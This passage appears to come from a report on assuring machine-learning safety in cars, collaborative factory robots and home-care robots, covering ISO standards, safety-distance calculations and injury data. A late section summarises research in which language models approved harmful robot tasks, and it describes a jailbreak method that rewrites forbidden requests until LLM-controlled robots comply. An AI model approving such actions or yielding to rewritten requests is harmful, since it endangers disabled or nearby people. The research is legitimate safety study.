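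Networks trained on much larger and more varied collections have better features, and Dietterich reports major improvements, but he also states that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. New objects are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many methods by showing them pairs of images, one familiar and one not, so that guessing would score 50 percent. On a large collection of photographs, the best methods picked out the unfamiliar image about 96 percent of the time when it was very different from the training data, but only about 80 percent of the time when it resembled a known class. The 80 percent figure is more relevant to a car, because an unusual pedestrian still looks much like other things on a street.

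Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95 percent of those but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes it would give 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a scene lasts ten seconds, that is between three and four alarms an hour, fewer than one in 100 of them correct. A car that braked hard each time would endanger people behind it, and a car that asked remote staff for help would soon overload them. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more unfamiliar scenes. Uber faced the same choice when it delayed its car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

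An unfamiliar input is also only a rough sign of error. A detector can miss a pedestrian in an ordinary scene and recognize one in a costume absent from its training data.

Monitors can also record near misses, so that engineers find a fault before it injures someone. But near misses can be hard to detect. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, the car's log shows that it stayed far enough away. To recognise the near miss, the monitor would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved.

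### How far to trust the learned part

These techniques reflect two views of what engineers should try to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability view, which is that engineers should trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with guards and backups. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality this way. The trustworthiness view is that engineers should assure the learned part itself through better training, testing and analysis.

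Dietterich's work is mostly of the second kind. He wants developers to search for situations where a model fails, instead of collecting whatever data they can get. One program he describes, AdvSim, alters the movements of other road users in recorded traffic scenes to cause as much trouble as possible. This raised collisions in simulation by 376 percent. After the developers retrained the driving model on the altered scenes, it still collided in 17.7 percent of cases. These scenes are far harder than normal driving, so the figure is not a crash rate for ordinary roads, but it shows that one round of retraining left many failures unfixed.

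Another method looks for failures and also estimates how often they would occur in use. When it was applied to a network that detects runways, 57 percent of the cases the method chose were failures, compared with 0.6 percent of randomly chosen cases. The estimated failure rate was about one in 170. Getting such an estimate from few tests is an advance, but the rate is worse than even the one in a thousand that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance. The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

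Bloomfield and Rushby complain that supporters of the trustworthiness view often fail to ask how much harm a system could do and how much confidence that demands. They also regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative, which is consistent with the fact that verifiers can handle only small networks in closed-loop systems. But they accept that a car needs both approaches, because its runtime guards also depend on perception.

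The better choice depends on whether a conventional sensor can measure the danger directly. If it can, the dependability view is clearly stronger. Engineers can keep an aircraft inside a set boundary, or limit the force of a factory robot's arm, even if they have hardly any confidence in the model controlling the machine. On an open road, readable rules can stop a car from driving too close to a vehicle it has detected. This prevents many possible decision errors, but engineers must still trust the car's perception.

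Engineers need evidence of how reliably a guard catches errors, just as they would for a human supervisor. If they can read the whole guard, including how it perceives, they can get much of that evidence from the design. A guard that relies on a learned detector needs more testing, because most of the evidence has to come from observing whether it catches real or staged errors.

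## Collaborative industrial robots

For decades, factories protected people from robot arms by fencing the arms in and stopping them when someone opened the gate. Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023) point out in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots* that workplace rules could then protect workers largely independently of what the robot did. An arm that moved to the wrong place could damage only the equipment inside the fence.

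Some factories have since removed the fence so that an arm can, for example, hold a part while a worker fastens it. The worker's safety then depends on how the arm moves. An arm moving at 1 metre a second crosses a 20-centimetre gap in a fifth of a second, before anyone could press an emergency stop button. The arm is therefore autonomous with respect to sudden collisions, even with a trained person beside it.

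### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with tools, workpieces and a program for a particular job. The 2011 edition listed ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details, so ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016.

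The 2025 edition incorporates most of that specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the documents clause by clause and finds that the formula for a safe distance between worker and robot is now in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are still in an advisory annex, but integrators must now measure the force and pressure of any contact their design allows.

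ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. Part 2 of the standard contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues to show how much the load matters. The standard covers only workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults.

Neither part has an entry on machine learning in its table of contents or its list of main changes, although both lists include cybersecurity. Adigun and colleagues complained in 2021 that the robot standards of the time did not specifically explain how to handle learned components. An integrator using a learned detector as a safety function therefore has to meet the usual reliability targets without guidance specific to such components. Collaborative applications commonly aim for performance level d, which requires an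 average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the EU listed both parts of the standard in September 2026 as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so companies that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive. A3 (2025), the American automation association, published a revised US robot safety standard in September 2025.

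### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The required distance is the sum of:

- the distance the worker covers before the robot has stopped
- the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake
- the robot's stopping distance
- an intrusion allowance, for how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it
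- the uncertainties in the measured positions of the worker and the robot.

Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards the worker at 1.0. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, decelerating at a constant rate. The integrator allows 0.20 metres for intrusion and 0.10 for the uncertainties.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
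|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 0.20 |
| Measurement uncertainties | assumed | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.19** |

The robot must begin to stop while the worker is still about 1.2 metres away. More than half of that distance allows for the worker's movement.

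The walking speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that this standard prescribes 1.6 metres a second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. Using the higher speed would raise the total to 1.35 metres. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, the intrusion allowance in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 40, the allowance is 208 millimetres, close to the figure in the example.

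A robot can also slow down as someone approaches. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same reaction time and braking, the arm in the example would need only about 0.6 metres. The formula still tends to stop robots more often than necessary, because it assumes people keep moving at a constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur during a worst-case stop. The controller then limits the robot's movements to keep that gap safe.

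Either calculation requires a reliable stopping time, which is easier to measure for an arm bolted to the floor than for a humanoid robot. A humanoid may fall if it stops abruptly, and its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

### When the sensor is a learned detector

A light curtain reacts to a worker and a trolley in the same way, which makes it dependable but causes needless stops. A camera with a learned detector can tell the two apart and locate the worker's arms. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025), for example, proposes detecting people with an ordinary colour camera, because physical barriers and complete shutdowns slow production.

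The worker and the robot both keep moving during recognition. If the detector adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, the required distance grows by 0.2 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52 metres, from about 1.2 to about 1.7 metres. The floor space for a full circle around the arm roughly doubles, which may cancel the benefit of removing the fence.

A missed detection is worse than a delay. The robot is supposed to compare the required distance with the measured one, but if the detector misses the worker, there is no measured distance. The robot continues at full speed, and its reaction time in effect lasts until the detector finds the worker. Each second the worker goes undetected adds 2.6 metres to the required distance. The allowance for uncertainty covers only errors of a few centimetres in a measured position, so it doesn't help when the worker is missing from the data.

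No fixed separation distance can protect a person if the detector can miss them for an unlimited time. The integrator has to show that long misses are rare enough, as with a car's pedestrian detector. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a learned detector used this way is an unassured guard.

### An attempt to certify one

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify this risk. One neural network estimates the positions of 13 of the worker's joints from camera images, and another predicts where those joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The system surrounds each predicted position with a sphere. A conventional program then lets the arm make its next movement only if the arm could still stop afterwards without touching the space the worker might occupy.

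The researchers set the size of the spheres using conformal prediction. They compared the networks' predictions with recordings they had kept out of training, measured how large the errors were relative to the networks' own estimates of uncertainty, and scaled the spheres to contain the true position 99.99 percent of the time. This method doesn't require anyone to understand how the networks reach their predictions, but the guarantee holds only if the worker's movements resemble those in the recordings.

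On test recordings, the median volume of the spheres was 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 under the usual assumption that any body part can move at 2 metres a second in any direction, so the arm would have to stop less often. To estimate the danger, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four replays led to a collision that the program had judged safe. From this they calculated, with 99.999 percent confidence, a rate of at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside performance level d.

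They describe this result as "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. The certification standard also requires a suitable control architecture and protection against hardware and software faults. Their system has only one channel, with no backup if it fails.

The bound is also less general than its confidence level suggests. All the test recordings show one person, and the recordings used to set the size of the spheres all show one other person. The simulated worker was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the worker were there for the whole hour and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be about 26 times higher, or one dangerous failure in 40,000 hours.

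The system also assumes that exactly one person is present. If the camera finds nobody, the software treats the image as unfamiliar and continues with its earlier predictions, which run out within 0.4 seconds. This is sensible if the camera has missed a worker, but the software would do the same if the worker had left. Thumm and colleagues defer handling people who enter or leave to future work.

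The median computing time was about 66 milliseconds, roughly two-thirds of it spent checking for unfamiliar input. At the speeds in the earlier example, a delay of 66 milliseconds would add about 17 centimetres to the required distance. But a safety calculation must use the longest delay, not the median, and the researchers have not yet established the longest delay.

In one comparison, they tried a more cautious design that used learning only to locate the worker and assumed the standard 2 metres a second for movement after that. The bound on dangerous failures fell to about a sixth, but the design needed the larger volume. A factory with enough space may therefore be better off using learning to locate workers but not to predict their movement.

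### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact below set limits. A safety controller restricts the arm's speed and force, and designers round the arm's edges, pad its surfaces and spread any contact over a larger area. The standard has separate limits for a brief impact, after which the body part can move away, and for clamping, where it is trapped. The limits apply whether the arm touches a worker, a trolley or nothing, so they protect people without the robot having to recognise them.

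This protection makes the robot slower and limits what it can carry. In the model used in ISO/TS 15066, the worker and the robot are two masses, and the body part between them acts as a spring. If F is the largest permitted force, k the stiffness of the spring, and m and M the effective masses of the worker and the robot, the highest safe speed is:

v = F / √(kμ), where μ = mM / (m + M)

Suppose a brief impact on the chest may not exceed 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the worker's effective mass is 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kilograms, including its load, may then move at up to about 0.58 metres a second. For an arm with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.40 metres a second. The arm in the earlier example moved at 1.0 metre a second, so it would have to slow by 40 to 60 percent, even when nobody was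 near.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that separation monitoring or ordinary fences will often suit fast work better. They also expect the compulsory measurements to raise engineering costs, even for simple applications.

### A learned planner inside fixed limits

Force limits make it possible to tolerate an inscrutable planner. If the arm that Grant and colleagues sent to an object's old position had met a worker's forearm there, suitable force limits and a blunt gripper would have kept the collision from causing injury. Engineers would not need to know how often the planner makes such mistakes, because the controller that enforces the limits is an assured guard.

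The guard also makes updates easier, because retraining the planner does not change the speed limit, which a separate controller enforces. The limit stays valid as long as the arm, its tool and its load remain within what the integrator tested.

A learned planner can, however, take the robot outside those conditions. A force that is harmless when spread over a padded surface can drive a screwdriver through a hand. A heavy part is dangerous if the gripper drops it, even when the arm is moving slowly, because after falling one metre the part is travelling at about 4.4 metres a second, several times faster than the arm is allowed to move. A planner that chooses which objects to pick up could also choose a hot bolt instead of tissues.

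The place of contact matters too. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators rely on experience to choose the critical points for measuring forces. They can do this for an arm that repeats a written program, but a learned planner may trap a hand against a table at a point nobody tested, or approach a worker's face, where much less force is acceptable. Adigun and colleagues describe a demonstration robot that keeps learning from its operator's gestures while it works, so its movements could change after testing.

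Integrators can deal with many of these cases simply, by fitting a blunt gripper, keeping hazardous objects out of reach and using conventional software limits to keep the arm away from head height and from places where it could trap someone. If the job requires a sharp tool, a heavy part or high speed, they have to keep people at a distance instead. A light curtain or a fence can often do that. The difficulty remains when people must work close to a dangerous arm and only a learned detector can locate them.

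### What accident records show

Robots were involved in 41 workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, mostly because they struck or crushed someone. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

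An arm working within proper force limits should not amputate a finger or fracture a skull, so most of the accidents with stationary robots probably involved arms without such limits, dangerous tools or failed safeguards. These accidents are evidence of what an unrestricted arm can do to someone within reach, rather than of how well force limiting works.

Compensation claims include less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that 75.7 percent of the claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. The claims cost more than $8.3 million in total, 91 percent of it for injuries that kept people off work. The high share of claims involving collaborative arms does not show that these arms are more dangerous than fenced ones, because people spend far more time within reach of them. A fair comparison would need injuries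 per hour of shared work.

The records are also poor at identifying causes. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker crushed to death by a robot arm in February 2024, but also one who died of natural causes. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace-safety research, says that a standard classification of robot injuries would help investigators identify and monitor cases. Investigators in Washington State still search for cases by keyword. The totals from these records do not separate robots with learned components from other robots, so they cannot show whether machine learning has made factory robots safer or more dangerous.

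### Are "smart" robots doubly dangerous?

Vecellio Segate and Daly argue that smart collaborative robots combine the "black-box unforeseeability" of machine learning with the ordinary risks of working close to a machine. They add that the two could interact if a worker tries to correct the robot and the robot treats the correction as noise.

Concern about inscrutability is justified for a fast arm that relies on a learned detector to avoid people, since a single unexplained miss can leave a worker unprotected. It is much less justified for a slow arm with a blunt gripper and independent force limits, which may be just as unpredictable but is unlikely to injure anyone.

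Vecellio Segate and Daly propose that the robots themselves enforce workplace safety rules, which they think may be safer and cheaper than leaving enforcement to people. A conventional controller already enforces a written speed limit. But if a learned model had to interpret the rules in each new situation, the safety function would include a component that engineers cannot read.

*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) objects that the robot standards concentrate on collisions and largely overlook fear, fatigue and inattention. Force limiting does leave this gap, because a sudden movement that would be harmless on contact can still startle someone holding a knife. The paper also argues that robots that learn will need safety measures that evolve with them. A force limit set for the human body need not change whenever the planner does, but the integrator may have to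 remeasure the contact forces if the planner starts moving the arm in new ways.

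## Personal-care and household robots

A factory can keep people away from a dangerous arm, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. The main international standard for such machines is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) defines a personal care robot as one that contributes directly to people's quality of life, excluding medical uses, and concentrates on three types:

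- A mobile servant robot travels around and handles objects or exchanges information, for example by fetching a drink.
- A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens a person's own movements. The user may wear it, like a powered suit, or hold it, like a powered walking aid.
- A person carrier robot takes people to a destination, usually at low speed in pedestrian areas.

The standard excludes toys, medical and industrial robots, and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

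### What ISO 13482 requires

Makers must identify the hazards of each design and reduce them, starting with changes to the machine itself. They must give particular attention to wrong autonomous decisions, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and people or pets that move unexpectedly. Any safety function the robot relies on, such as control of its speed, force or balance, must be reliable enough for the risk.

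ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide to applying the standard, uses the example of a robot that fetches objects and pours drinks for elderly people at home. It has one arm, weighs 150 kilograms and travels at up to 1 metre a second with almost no human intervention. ISO classes it as high-risk because it has an arm and is neither small nor light. The example restricts the robot to floors without steps and to harmless objects, which excludes knives and anything very hot. If the robot uses a learned model to recognise objects, the restriction to harmless ones can fail when the model mistakes a knife for a spoon.

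The robot's weight also limits how fast it can safely move. Using the chest figures given earlier for factory arms, a 150-kilogram robot could safely bump into a working adult at no more than about 0.32 metres a second, a third of its top speed. It therefore has to detect people and slow down before it reaches them.

### Why care is a hard case

A personal-care robot often has to touch people to do its job, so it cannot simply stop at every contact, whereas factory designers can often treat contact as an accident to prevent or soften. The care robot has to distinguish intended contact, such as holding a person's hand, from contact that is about to cause harm, such as trapping a wrist.

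A personal-care or household robot may touch people who are easily hurt. The force limits for factory robots assume working adults, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 notes that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions. ISO hoped that later editions would include figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

A person receiving care cannot be expected to supervise the robot. ISO's guide rates hazards partly by whether someone can notice the danger and has time to avoid it, which is close to what car engineers call controllability. Someone with dementia may not recognise the danger, and someone who cannot stand may be unable to avoid it. A family member who could step in may be at work when the robot makes a mistake.

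Homes also differ far more than factory workstations do. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot behaves dangerously in fewer than 1 percent of homes, its maker would have to test it in about 300 randomly chosen homes without a dangerous failure. Testing it for ten times as long in each of 30 homes would not be a substitute, because the rug or staircase that causes a failure may be in a home the robot has never entered.

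### Criticism and revision of the standard

Some critics, including Fosch Villaronga (2016) in *ISO 13482:2014 and Its Confusing Categories*, object to how ISO 13482 sorts robots. A powered suit that strengthens a healthy person is a physical assistant robot, but the same suit is a medical robot if it compensates for a disability. ISO's guide classifies a machine that moves a patient between bed and wheelchair as medical, whereas *Robots & Risk* lists help with getting out of bed among the tasks of physical assistant robots. A doctor could see an 85-year-old with weak legs as a patient, while a robot maker sees her as an ordinary customer. These views would put the robot under different standards, even though the danger of dropping her is the same.

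*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report that calls for standards designed for homes with children, pets and untrained users. The report proposes modelling these standards on ISO 13482 but enforcing them through national law.

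ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with one that covers service robots in both homes and businesses. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for carrying people, so it would no longer cover person carriers, one of the original three types. It adds a chapter on wearable robots and a section on cybersecurity. In June 2026 ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition remained in force.

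Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticised the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026). According to the interview, the revision covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The complaint about testing seems too strong. ISO's published contents list for the 2024 draft pairs most hazards with a section on verification and validation, and includes a binding annex on how reliable safety functions must be. A companion report describes tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions, according to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*. But the draft's contents list has no entry on machine learning, and manufacturers that follow a test procedure still need to know what error rate is acceptable.

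### Lifting a person from a bed

Suppose a two-armed robot lifts a 60-kilogram woman half a metre above her mattress, turns, and lowers her into a wheelchair. A neural network estimates the position of her limbs from camera images. Partway through, a blanket slides over her left arm, and the network can no longer locate it.

If the robot continues, it may crush the woman's arm against the bed rail. If it stops, its arms must hold her in the air, supporting her weight of about 590 newtons, and she may be frightened, struggle and slide off. A fall of half a metre takes about a third of a second and ends at 3.1 metres a second, which could break the hip of someone with fragile bones. If the robot lowers her at 10 centimetres a second, she reaches the mattress in five seconds, provided that the mattress is still there and her arm isn't beneath her.

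The least dangerous choice depends on how far the lift has progressed:

| Position | Continue | Stop and hold | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the mattress | The turn may trap her arm | Tolerable for a short time | Probably safest, unless her arm is underneath |
| Between bed and wheelchair | The rail may catch her arm | She may struggle and fall | Nothing underneath to support her |
| Just above the wheelchair | Probably safest, if the chair has not moved | She may slide off the edge | Same as continuing |

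The correct action depends on what is beneath the woman and where her arm is, but the robot's perception has just become unreliable. A guard such as Simplex would have no simple safe action to fall back on while she is between the bed and the wheelchair.

ISO 13482 partly accounts for this problem by distinguishing a safe state from a protective stop, an orderly end to the robot's motion. According to ISO's guide, a robot can also reach a safe state in other ways, such as slowing down or avoiding an obstacle. During the lift, however, stopping, slowing down and moving away can all leave the woman in danger.

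Remote staff could help only with slower dangers. If the woman is hanging calmly, someone watching through a camera may have time to find her arm and choose what to do. But a fall takes a third of a second, which is too fast for anyone to react, so the robot is autonomous in preventing a fall even when a person is watching.

Engineers can make the problem much easier by changing the machine. A sling under the woman's body, as in an ordinary patient hoist, would keep her from sliding off, whatever the network does. Brakes that lock when the power fails would keep the arms from dropping her. A design that never raises her more than 10 centimetres above a supporting surface would limit the impact speed of a fall to about 1.4 metres a second. Force sensors in the arms could detect her weight shifting without having to recognise her limbs. However, the supporting surface needs space and somebody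 has to fit the sling, which may still require a trained carer.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Engineers usually stop a dangerous machine by cutting the power to its motors, but a robot that balances on two legs then falls over. NEO, a household humanoid made by the company 1X, is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.68), or about 7 metres a second. Bending its knees on the way down would soften the landing, but that requires power and working balance control, and an emergency stop that immediately cuts the power removes both.

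In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather calls stability the number one safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully covers the risks of dynamic balance. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the work, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

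Even then, the standard will not apply to homes. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. The revised ISO 13482 has sections on power failure, mechanical stability and stability control, but it is a general standard for service robots. A maker of a household humanoid will have to combine it with any applicable parts of an industrial standard.

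Designers can avoid most of this hazard by using wheels. When LG presented its household robot CLOiD in January 2026, it said it had chosen a wheeled base with a low centre of gravity partly so the robot would be less likely to tip if a child or pet bumped into it. Such a base can stand still without power, but it cannot climb stairs.

### What companies sell and test

Few humanoids work in homes so far. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an International Federation of Robotics press release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz. The federation adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

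1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. The company says NEO can do some chores by itself, such as opening doors and fetching objects, and that owners can schedule a remote worker to guide it through chores it has not learned. Joanna Stern tried NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* shortly before the launch, and a human operator controlled everything she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water took more than a minute, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. Her test showed a large difference between the advertised product and what NEO could then do alone, though it is weak evidence of how NEO performs after a year of further training.

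NEO's remote operator has much closer control than a robotaxi's remote assistants do, because the operator moves NEO's arms directly. But according to 1X, a controller trained through reinforcement learning, not the operator, balances the robot. An operator who notices that NEO has begun to fall therefore probably cannot stop the fall.

Other household robots combine learned and conventional software. Many robot vacuum cleaners use a learned model to recognise cables and shoes, but use simple infrared sensors to measure the distance to the floor and avoid driving down the stairs. The learned model can therefore fail without causing a fall. Sunday, a Californian start-up, trains its wheeled robot Memo on recordings of people doing chores in special gloves, and announced plans to place it with 50 households from late 2026.

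Robots that lift or turn people are further from use in ordinary homes. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a 140-kilogram robot that could lift someone from a bed, but RIKEN never sold it. In early 2025 Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid that rolled a man onto his side, a movement carers use to change nappies and prevent bedsores. Its developers expected it to be ready for care homes around 2030.

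Simpler lifting machines are already available. Hug, from the Japanese company Fuji, helps a person from a bed into a wheelchair. A carer operates it, so it needs no learned model to decide what to do. The anthropologist James Wright observed it in a Japanese care home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it from room to room took too long. The carer's presence solved much of the safety problem, but it also meant the machine saved little work.

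### Language models as decision-makers

Robot makers increasingly use language models to turn a spoken request into a series of actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Andrew Hundt and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models would recognise harmful requests. They gave several models written descriptions of robot tasks and asked whether each task was acceptable and feasible. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. Most accepted taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and some accepted brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

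The researchers also found discrimination. Asked to choose a robot's behaviour towards people described by religion, nationality or disability, one of the models proposed that the robot show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews. The study shows that a model can converse fluently about care and still approve an action that would leave a disabled person stranded. Most of the models dated from 2023 and 2024, so it does not show how often current ones would make these mistakes.

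Whether taking a wheelchair is harmful also depends on who needs it, whether they agreed, and whether they will be able to get it back. The robot needs this information to judge a request correctly. A user who has moved to the sofa, for example, may want the robot to park the chair in the hall. A model that refused every such request would pass a simple text test but be a poor helper.

Later tests added a simulated home. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested robot programs driven by language models on 750 household tasks, some of them hazardous. The most cautious program refused only 10 percent of the detailed hazardous instructions, and replacing its language model made little difference. *IS-Bench* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) covered 388 dangers that arise during ordinary chores, across 161 scenarios. Models prompted to reason about safety took fewer risks but often completed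 fewer chores.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models written rules of conduct and tested them on questions drawn partly from hospital injury reports. With the best rules, the models' answers matched human judgements 84.3 percent of the time. The questions concentrate on difficult situations, and nobody has measured how often those occur in a home, so this figure does not show how often a robot would behave safely there.

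All of these tests can overestimate a robot's safety, because a text description or a simulator gives the model cleaner information than a camera in a cluttered bedroom. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests when given an accurate description of the situation. If the robot fails to perceive the crucial fact in ten of the 100 cases, such as that the person needs the cane to stand, and the model then complies, it refuses only about 89. The tests can also overestimate the danger, since a model may approve an action that the robot is too weak or slow to perform.

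Experiments on physical robots suggest that a language model's harmful answers can lead to harmful actions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used a program that rewrites a forbidden request until the language model accepts it. They tried it on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, and it succeeded with every harmful task they attempted. These were deliberate attacks, so the result is better evidence about security than about how a robot would respond to a confused user.

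A vision-language-action model poses a further difficulty because it may produce movements without first writing an answer that software could check, so developers have to train and test the movements themselves. *SafeVLA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to complete household tasks while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour low. In simulation, it reduced that measure by about 84 percent compared with the best earlier method and completed slightly more tasks. Some unsafe behaviour remained, and the measure covered only the kinds the researchers chose to penalise.

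A separate controller that limits speed and force, as on a factory arm, can keep a care robot from hitting someone hard, but it cannot detect that the robot is gently carrying away a cane its owner will soon need.

### What the lack of injury data means

Very little is known about injuries from household robots. The American records of robot accidents described earlier cover workplaces, and robot makers, unlike robotaxi companies, do not have to report every injury for publication. The available evidence is mostly single cases. The *Guardian* reported that in 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her.

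In a November 2025 lawsuit, a former head of product safety at Figure, an American humanoid maker that wants to sell robots for the home, alleged that its robots could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure called his allegations false and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if true, the allegations do not show how often the robots would injure people at home.

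A lack of reported injuries would be weak evidence of safety, because so few robots of this kind have worked in homes. Suppose 1,000 household humanoids each work two hours a day for a year, their makers learn of every injury, and none is serious. That is 730,000 hours, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury in about 240,000 hours. The same fleet would need more than four years without a serious injury to show that the rate is below one in a million hours.

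Lifting people would produce evidence faster, because each lift is a separate trial. Forty-one robots that each lifted someone twice a day could complete about 30,000 lifts in a year. If they dropped nobody, their maker could claim fewer than one drop in 10,000 lifts. At worst, a user lifted twice a day would be dropped about once every 14 years, but a fleet of 1,000 robots could still drop 73 people each year.

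## Safety cases, standards and law for learned components

The maker of a lifting robot might have a record of 30,000 successful lifts, a proof about its force controller and a risk assessment for its sling. None of these shows by itself that the robot is safe, so engineers combine them in a safety case. When the robot contains a learned model, engineers can no longer assume that somebody understands the design, and the safety case also has to make up for that.

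### How the 4+1 principles fail

The 4+1 principles of software safety still describe what engineers should achieve, but the usual ways of meeting them do not work for learned software.

Principle 1 calls for requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. For a detector, engineers usually have to write such a requirement as an error rate, but a detector can meet the rate and still make dangerous errors. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that must find stop signs in 95 percent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of one. A detector could meet this on average by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, or by finding 19 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. The second detector would send the car through a junction without stopping. SMIRK's developers partly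 guarded against this by requiring that, in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector miss the pedestrian at most once.

Under Principle 2, engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they make it more detailed. With a learned component, they have to turn the requirement into scores and training data, which can change its meaning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with the requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box around a pedestrian be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. A car could fail this requirement and still brake for the pedestrian. SMIRK's tests had this problem because they counted a badly fitting box around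 a real child as a false detection.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Most of the evidence for a detector comes from test results, which cover only the inputs tested. Paterson and colleagues suggest calculating how much simulated fog a stop-sign network can tolerate before it misclassifies a sign. The result covers every fog level up to that limit, but only for the signs in the test collection, and only if real fog resembles the simulated fog.

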